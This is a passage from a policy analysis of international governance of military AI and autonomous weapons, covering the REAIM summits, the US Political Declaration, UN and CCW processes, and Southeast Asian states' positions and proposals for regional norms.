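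The shared sponsorship shows that those two governments regarded the efforts as complementary, but not that other governments did. A foreign ministry with a small disarmament staff might well prefer the General Assembly, where every state has a seat. Vestner and Cleobury's *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)* describes the Assembly's process as more formal and, for states, more inclusive than REAIM, whose hosts did not invite Russia, for example. Just Security's *AI in the Military Domain* adds that states of all sizes already struggle to keep up with the number of UN working groups.

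The behaviour of the two largest powers somewhat supports Harjani and Liu's argument. China did not endorse the Blueprint in September 2024, two months before the first resolution passed the Assembly's First Committee, so its change of position came before the UN process began. The United States did not move to the UN. It voted for the 2024 resolution but against the 2025 one, saying the later one risked an "unwelcome and unhelpful path" towards global governance, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*.

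There is little evidence of why the other states dropped out. The 2025 resolution passed by 167 votes to five with five abstentions, according to the United Nations, but voting to hold a meeting commits a government to much less than endorsing principles for its own forces does. The attendance of 85 states at A Coruña suggests that they had not lost interest in REAIM, though some may have come without wanting another document. The effect of the delay also cannot be separated from that of the UN process by date, because the two overlapped. Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, describe 2025 as a year in which UN work on military AI expanded, and REAIM was waiting for its third summit during the same months. Settling the question would require asking the governments that endorsed the Blueprint but not Pathways to Action for their reasons.

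In February, Harjani and Liu could not say whether there would be a fourth summit. In June, Kenya's technology envoy announced in Geneva that Nairobi would host it. *Kenya to host global military AI summit in 2027* (Etyang, 2026) notes that Kenya will be the first host from the Global South. The summit was originally set for 7 and 8 April 2027, but *Kenya Champions Responsible Military Artificial Intelligence (AI) to Shape Global Security*, published by Kenya's Ministry of Defence in October, gives the dates as 14 and 15 April.

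Harjani wants the Nairobi summit to stop treating a document as its main product. He suggests working groups that would write guidelines on particular problems, a permanent platform for talking to companies, and regional consultations that do more to build expertise. He thinks REAIM is still useful for technical questions that do not suit the General Assembly, such as how AI affects military decisions and how to test systems. His plan for the Blueprint 18 months earlier also included working groups and regional consultations, but this time he does not say who would pay for them. If the summit gives up outcome documents, observers will lose the list of endorsing states, which Harjani and Liu treat as a measure of support for limits on military AI.

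### The Political Declaration

The United States announced its Political Declaration at the first REAIM summit, in February 2023. The final version contains ten measures, most of them about how a government should manage its own forces. Endorsing states agree to conduct legal reviews, have senior officials oversee high-consequence uses such as weapons, and test systems throughout their life cycle. They should define what each system is for and be able to disengage or deactivate one that behaves in unintended ways. They also agree to train the people who use AI or approve its use to understand its limits and not simply trust its output. This training addresses the rubber-stamp problem more directly than requiring human approval does, but no outside body checks whether states provide it.

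In November 2023, 45 countries joined, among them Britain, France, Japan, Singapore and South Korea, but not China, as Wang, in *US-led AI declaration on responsible military use sees 45 countries join*, reported. The State Department presented the declaration as a basis for sharing good practice and helping states to build capacity. Some of that began at a plenary meeting in March 2024, where the endorsing states formed three working groups, on assurance, accountability and oversight. (Harjani's July 2026 paper puts the meeting in November 2024, but his own paper of January 2025 says March, and so does the date of a press report to which the later paper links.)

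There has been no second plenary. In *Military AI Governance in 2024*, Harjani (2025) warned ten days before Donald Trump returned to office that the new administration might abandon the declaration, and he doubted that the United States would keep taking part in other forums on military AI. Both predictions have held up well. Harjani reported in July 2026 that all efforts to advance the declaration had paused at the start of 2025, and according to Just Security, the United States has suspended them. The commitments formally remain, but the United States no longer convenes the states that made them.

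In the same paper, Harjani also argued that REAIM's success had "nudged the superpowers in a positive direction", citing votes by both China and the United States for the 2024 resolution on military AI. A year later the United States voted against the successor resolution, which undermined his argument. A change of president had affected American policy much more than two summits organised by smaller countries.

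Those summits have proved more durable than the declaration, however, probably because of how they are organised. The declaration depended on one government to call the meetings, whereas REAIM has moved from host to host and so could continue when the United States lost interest. Their survival is a modest achievement if the commitments remain weak, and Harjani concedes that enforceable limits on military AI are difficult to impose without binding agreements. He defends work on norms mainly because such agreements may not come soon, or at all.

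### The UN exchange and the talks between China and the United States

The exchange arranged by Resolution 80/58 took place in Geneva from 15 to 17 June 2026. It was the first UN meeting on military AI in general, and was open to all states and to companies, researchers and campaigners. The United States did not attend. Participants worried that AI speeds up decisions in combat and leaves less time for judgement, which could lead to escalation and more civilian deaths. Klare reports that their proposals ranged from a binding ban on AI in targeting to exchanges of information and a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill people. They agreed on none of these, and Russia firmly opposed binding measures.

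Further talks had more support. According to Just Security, most states wanted a new UN process, and many favoured an open-ended working group, which any member state could join. China supported a new process. Russia said it could accept one that worked by consensus and included all the major powers, and it called REAIM "destructive". Consensus might keep Russia involved, but the same rule has deadlocked the talks on LAWS. The sponsors also had to choose between starting a process that might overlap with the GGE's work and waiting and losing momentum, because the General Assembly's First Committee met in October, before the CCW Review Conference had decided the GGE's future.

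Joris, Siatitsa and Falchetta, who work for human rights organisations and took part in the summit, write in *Human rights in the shadow of military exceptionalism* that the official sessions were disappointingly narrow. Delegates discussed IHL at length but said little about human rights law, even though military AI often relies on biometric data and mass surveillance. They also paid little attention to the companies that supply the models, computing power and software, and most of the big technology firms in the field did not take part. Teeratanabodee had made a similar complaint about the first REAIM summit. Harjani's proposed platform for companies would help to involve them, provided they had a reason to join.

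China and the United States also held a first round of bilateral talks on the risks of AI in Geneva in 2024, as Harjani notes. That November, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in Lima that humans, not AI, should decide on the use of nuclear weapons, although they signed no formal agreement. The understanding does not cover conventional weapons. If the two governments extended it to them, a rule that only required a person to take part in each decision would set a low standard. Lavender, as Liu describes it, would already meet that standard because a person formally approved each target.

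## Southeast Asian states: their positions and the proposals for regional norms

Most Southeast Asian states cannot block or approve anything in the GGE, because they have not joined the CCW. Liu (2025), in *Southeast Asia Can't Afford to Sit Out the "Killer Robots" Debate*, thinks staying out is a mistake. She argues that the definition of LAWS may cover weapons that the region's armed forces own or want, yet few Southeast Asian states take part in the talks where states shape that definition. The others therefore leave the rules to outsiders, including the major weapons manufacturers.

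### The weapons at stake

Liu's clearest example is Palma, a close-in weapon system on Vietnamese frigates. Such systems shoot at missiles seconds before impact, which leaves a sailor little time to approve each shot. Active protection systems do much the same for tanks, although Liu names no army in the region that has them. Both kinds of system probably fall within the GGE's agreed definition, because a gun with an automatic mode can choose among incoming missiles even if its crew usually controls the firing.

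However, being covered would probably require little change from Vietnam. Its Palma gun fires only at fast objects approaching its own ship, and the crew can switch it off, so it already meets most of the conditions in the GGE's December 2025 draft. Palma also comes from Russia, which resisted new restrictions throughout the Geneva talks.

Liu's argument is stronger for loitering munitions, which circle over an area until they have a target and then crash into it. She says Indonesia and Malaysia have taken an interest in them. Limits on area, duration and the number of strikes would affect how an army could use models that search for their own targets. A government choosing between models has good reason to find out which features a future rule might restrict, and to say which restrictions it could accept.

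Vietnam, Indonesia and Malaysia are not parties to the CCW, and a new protocol would bind only the states that accepted it, so the three could stay out and keep their weapons. Any effect on them would be indirect, for instance if a supplier joined the protocol and changed what it sold, or if other governments came to treat the rules as standard. Liu's warning depends on such an indirect effect, but she does not explain it.

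### What a newcomer could gain

Liu notes that parties to the CCW can vote in the GGE and observers cannot. Under the consensus rule, that vote is a power to block, which is most useful to a state whose refusal would ruin the agreement. It is less useful to Laos, because few people would think a protocol pointless if Laos stayed out.

Smaller states have other ways to influence the talks. Singapore joined the CCW only in 2023, and Liu reports that Austria and others have praised it for pragmatic contributions and real-life examples. The Philippines, which has taken part since the GGE began, was nominated as a Friend of the Chair, who holds consultations and helps build consensus. Singapore's experience suggests that a newcomer can be taken seriously within about two years if it sends people who know the subject. Liu does not identify any wording that either state changed, so it is hard to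 say how much their work achieved.

Her argument about the definition is also weaker now than when she made it. The wording was still open in December 2025, but by 2027 a state that joins will be presented with a definition the group has already accepted, and could reopen it only by attacking a compromise that took years to reach. The group has yet to settle the prohibitions and restrictions, which matter more to most governments than the definition, and will work on them until 2028.

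However, Liu says joining is a lengthy process that typically requires legislation, so a government that started now might become a party with little of the mandate left. Observer status is easier to obtain and still useful, even though observers cannot vote. Thailand, an observer, spoke little at the September 2025 session but joined other states in calling for negotiations.

### Where the states stand

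At least five Southeast Asian states participate in the GGE, because Thailand attends in addition to the region's four CCW parties. Liu writes in her summary that only four participate. The table combines her account of CCW membership with Harjani's list of states that had endorsed REAIM's Blueprint for Action.

| State | CCW status, December 2025 | Blueprint for Action, January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
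| Philippines, Singapore | Party | Endorsed |
| Cambodia, Laos | Party | Not endorsed |
| Brunei | Not a party | Endorsed |
| Vietnam | Signed but not ratified | Not endorsed |
| Thailand | Not a party; GGE observer | Not endorsed |
| Indonesia, Malaysia, Myanmar, Timor-Leste | Not a party | Not endorsed |

Only the Philippines and Singapore appear in both groups, and they differ over a treaty. The Philippines supports a legally binding instrument but did not join Brazil's September 2025 statement in favour of negotiations. Liu suggests that its delegation may have disliked the language or lacked time to consult Manila. Singapore joined Australia, Canada, the United Kingdom and others in a different statement, which discussed next steps without calling for negotiations.

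The Philippine case shows that a list of signatories can be a poor guide to what a government wants. Liu calls the positions and concerns of the region as a whole "unclear". She notes that Thailand called for negotiations soon after a border conflict with Cambodia in which armed drones caused damage. The timing makes a connection plausible, but she cites no Thai official who linked the two.

### Singapore's approach

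Singapore's defence ministry has had principles for military AI since 2021. In *Remarks by Minister for Defence Dr Ng Eng Hen*, Ng (2024) says they require AI to be responsible, reliable, robust and safe. They cover accountability for what a system does, the right level of testing, protection from the design stage onwards against cyberattacks and other hostile interference, and the risks if the AI fails.

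These are mainly standards for building and managing systems. As Ng describes them, they do not rule out any type of weapon or target. A force could follow all four and still use a LAWS if it had tested the weapon properly and someone was accountable for the results.

Singapore's diplomacy shows the same preference. Ng told the Seoul summit that countries with national principles would find it hard to achieve their goals without a global consensus. He endorsed the Blueprint because it was "aligned" with what Singapore was already doing, and urged everyone else to endorse it. Singapore also joined the US Political Declaration in 2023. It has put considerable effort into agreements that let states keep developing military AI, and has been more reserved about negotiating a treaty that might prevent them from doing so.

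Singapore's own military plans may be part of the reason. Muhammad Faizal Bin Abdul Rahman of RSIS notes that the Singapore Armed Forces announced in August 2025 that new soldiers would learn to operate drones, partly because of lessons from Ukraine. Such drones need not be autonomous, but a force expanding their use will want to know what any new rule would allow.

### Regional steps since 2024

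Singapore's defence ministry hosted the first REAIM consultation for Asia on 26 and 27 February 2024, with the Netherlands and South Korea. RSIS's *REAIM Regional Consultations Workshop* (2024) records that officials from 15 countries took part and that the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, a mediation organisation in Geneva, helped RSIS organise it. Similar meetings followed in Istanbul, Nairobi and Santiago. According to Harjani, participants stressed building expertise and coordinating within regions. Ng credits the meetings with helping to turn the first summit's general appeal into detailed recommendations. The meetings did less to win signatures in Southeast Asia, where only three states had endorsed the recommendations by January 2025.

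A year later, the ASEAN defence ministers met in Penang on 26 February 2025 and adopted their own joint statement on AI in the defence sector (ASEAN, 2025). They acknowledged that their armed forces were already incorporating AI, and named an arms race, miscalculation, overdependence and a lower threshold for conflict among the risks. They committed to responsible use and to the principle that "accountability and responsibility can never be transferred to machines". They also promised to share knowledge and training, to transfer technology on mutually agreed terms, and to bring AI into the work of the ADMM-Plus expert groups "where appropriate".

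The statement is valuable mainly because it includes Indonesia, Malaysia and Vietnam, which have no vote in the GGE and had not endorsed the Blueprint. But it does not mention autonomous weapons, and it refers to human judgement and control over the use of force only in its preamble, where the ministers recognise the need for this and other safeguards. Its commitments include no deadlines or reporting requirements. In July 2025 the foreign ministers went slightly further by expressing concern about the "negative consequences and impact of autonomous weapon systems" on security, but they also set no rules.

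More ambitious ideas came from the Network of ASEAN Defence and Security Institutions (NADI), an unofficial forum of the region's defence think tanks and military colleges that advises the ADMM. AI and cybersecurity was one of two topics at its September 2024 meeting in Siem Reap, according to the *Chairman's Report of Track II Network of ASEAN Defence and Security Institutions* (2024). In August 2025, NADI devoted a whole meeting in Pattaya to AI in defence.

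NADI's *Chairman's Report of Track II Network of ASEAN Defence and Security Institutions* (2025) lists what each speaker proposed in Pattaya. One Indonesian officer wanted a permanent working group under the ADMM and a code of responsible military AI with limits on use. Another asked for a binding code of conduct. The head of Malaysia's defence institute proposed common guidelines first and binding regional policies later, while a Philippine researcher suggested guidelines to keep military AI within IHL. Brunei's speaker favoured a code of practice and a shared research consortium to reduce dependence on foreign suppliers.

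The speakers' interest in a code is notable because many were serving officers, though they did not commit their governments. The calls for binding rules came from Indonesia and Malaysia, even though both remain outside the CCW. A regional code may appeal to them because they would help to write it. The meeting's joint recommendations were milder. According to RSIS's *NADI Meeting on "Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence"* (2025), members recommended that the ADMM "consider" developing a code of AI governance and a regional centre for sharing information on AI threats.

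The discussion also showed that people read the Penang statement loosely. Brunei's speaker credited it with stressing transparency and "human-in-the-loop" oversight, which usually means that a person approves each action. The statement uses neither term. Governments could just as easily read the statement as weaker than the ministers wrote it, since defence researchers already read it as stricter.

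### The Philippine chair in 2026

The Philippines took over as chair of the ADMM for 2026 and began by promising progress on AI. The Star's *Philippines aims to push for practical defence cooperation for Asean members* (2025) lists AI among the chair's key areas, along with maritime security, disaster resilience and peacekeeping.

AI then featured little in the main public accounts of the year's meetings. ASEAN's (2026) May summit statement promotes AI for small businesses and health services but does not mention it in the paragraph on defence. ASEAN's (2026) summary of the August meeting of senior defence officials does not mention AI either. On 28 October the ministers adopted two documents, one marking 50 years of the region's Treaty of Amity and Cooperation and the other marking 20 years of the ADMM. According to Angeles (2026) in *Gibo pushes rules-based defense cooperation at ADMM-Plus*,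 the Philippine defence secretary, Gilberto Teodoro, set out three priorities for the ADMM-Plus the next day: international law, practical cooperation, and food and energy security.

The expert groups may have done more on AI than these summaries show. Still, there is no public sign that the ministers took up the code NADI had recommended, and they seem to have given most of their attention to the anniversaries and the region's other troubles.

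### The RSIS proposals

In *AI in Defence*, Muhammad Faizal (2025) wants ASEAN to start with its existing bodies. The ADMM already runs a cyber defence network and a centre for cybersecurity and information, and the ADMM-Plus has an expert group on cybersecurity. He would use them to monitor the loss of human control, the failure of safeguards to keep up with technology, and cyber threats to the data and infrastructure AI depends on. Each country's contact officers would pass the findings to the relevant departments of their ministry. He also suggests exchanges with the ASEAN working group on civilian AI.

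He also suggests that navies use exercises to practise analysing vessel behaviour with AI and patrolling large areas with sea drones. They could apply what they learn to confidence-building measures, such as advance notice of drone deployments near maritime borders and a regional consensus on the minimum level of human oversight. He points to the May 2025 conflict between India and Pakistan as a warning, because both sides used drone swarms and loitering munitions. He fears that cheap unmanned weapons make small strikes more frequent, and that one such strike may set off a larger war.

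Advance notice would make a navy less likely to mistake a neighbour's drone surveying a shipping lane for the start of an attack. But states in the South China Sea disagree about where the borders are, so giving notice to a rival might look like accepting its claim. They could avoid this by giving coordinates and declaring that the notice has no bearing on sovereignty. An arrangement between defence ministries might also miss coast guard drones, because coast guards are often under other ministries.

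Agreeing on a minimum level of human oversight would be harder. Muhammad Faizal does not say what the minimum should be, and states in the GGE have accepted the same phrase while disagreeing about what it requires. A regional rule would need to specify whether a person must approve each strike or only be able to stop it.

An earlier paper by Muhammad Faizal (2025), *Harnessing Emerging Technologies in Defence*, helps to explain his caution. He argues that ASEAN must be useful if its members are to stay united, and looks for technology projects that would help. He suggests search-and-rescue drones, new tools for protecting undersea cables, and a chatbot for the ADMM's website. ASEAN's armies moved in this direction in a November 2025 statement, published by MINDEF (2025), that supports digital technologies in disaster relief. Such projects build contacts and expertise, but they do not address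 what weapons should be allowed to do. If unity is the goal, members will tend to postpone any rule that divides them.

Harjani's proposal depends more on leadership by Singapore, which he considers well placed to guide ASEAN on military AI because it co-hosts REAIM and convened the Asian consultation. He would have Singapore first persuade more neighbours to endorse the Blueprint, then help them build the capacity to carry it out. Singapore's position has improved since he wrote in January 2025. It took over the ADMM chair on 29 October 2026 and will chair ASEAN in 2027, as AsiaOne's *Singapore takes over ASEAN defence meetings chairmanship from the Philippines* (2026) reports. Kenya hosts the REAIM summit in April 2027, so Singapore could use its term to prepare a common regional position.

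A chair can set the agenda but cannot make other members agree. The Philippines also held the chair and named AI as a priority, but with few public results. Singapore has experience of testing and workshops to share, which makes it a better leader on those subjects than on a treaty. It is more reserved about a treaty than the Philippines and Thailand, so it could hardly speak for them on that question.

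### A regional agreement on lethal AI

Ngô Di Lân, a researcher at the Diplomatic Academy of Vietnam, proposes much stricter rules in the Lowy Institute's *Time for an ASEAN agreement on lethal AI*. He wants a narrow, time-bound agreement that would ban systems that select and strike people without further human oversight, and require a human veto over any lethal action. States would notify one another of tests, set up a hotline for incidents and suspend the riskiest deployments for at least three to five years.

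Ngô argues that the region's armed forces will lag behind the great powers for years and will import their autonomous systems. The software and training will reflect the supplier's ideas about when to shoot, which may not suit crowded seas or borders where soldiers and civilians mix. Agreed limits would give buyers something to demand from suppliers. This is a better reason for small states to act than Liu's fear of losing weapons, because it applies even if those states never join a treaty in Geneva.

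Ngô distinguishes systems that need a person's approval to fire from systems that a person can only abort, and he warns that events may move from detection to detonation within seconds. A veto that lasts a few seconds would formally satisfy his rule but protect almost nobody. A veto would also be useless once an enemy jammed the link to the weapon, unless the weapon had to call off its attack when it lost the link. The agreement would therefore have to require approval before firing, or at least set a minimum time for a person to refuse.

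Ngô's model is the treaty that made Southeast Asia a nuclear-weapon-free zone. It is a regional precedent, but not an encouraging one. Its members gave up weapons that none of them had, whereas their armed forces are already adopting AI and drones. Compliance would be harder to verify, because inspectors can look for nuclear material, whereas a software update may be enough to make a supervised drone autonomous. Ngô also hopes that outside powers would respect the new rules. In May 2026, more than 30 years after the nuclear treaty was signed, ASEAN's leaders were still inviting nuclear powers to sign its protocol without reservations. China and the United States would have at least as much reason to avoid limits on drones in the South China Sea.

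### Non-interference, capacity and consensus

ASEAN members prefer to stay out of one another's internal affairs. Harjani expects this to make legal reviews of weapons difficult to promote, since a request to see a neighbour's review would involve its military secrets. Training officials to conduct reviews is easier because nobody has to disclose the results. Giving notice of drone flights is also fairly compatible with non-interference, as it concerns activity near a shared border. Ngô's ban would require a way to check what a neighbour's software does, which ASEAN governments seem unlikely to accept soon.

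Unequal capacity among states affects all the proposals. Myanmar's speaker at Pattaya, Brigadier General Win Bo, pointed to limited funding and infrastructure in some member states. A ministry with no specialists can answer a hotline, but it cannot test a targeting program or judge a supplier's assurances. Harjani's emphasis on building capacity is therefore sound, though it would need funding. Capacity building should also come before states have to prove that they meet any minimum standard of oversight.

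Win Bo made a similar point about consensus, which he said preserved unity and trust but could slow the adoption of stronger policies. Ngô's proposed agreement would address this by taking effect after a set number of ratifications, so willing states could start without the rest. That works for a ban that each state applies to its own forces, but less well for notices and hotlines, which are useful only if both sides of a dispute take part.

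For that reason, it may be best to start with arrangements between pairs of neighbours, with ASEAN providing a common form for the notices. The neighbours who most need an arrangement may find it hardest to agree on one. Cambodia and Thailand fought along their border in July 2025. When the region's defence institutes met in Thailand the following month to discuss AI, Cambodia was the only ASEAN member at the time that was not on the attendance list.
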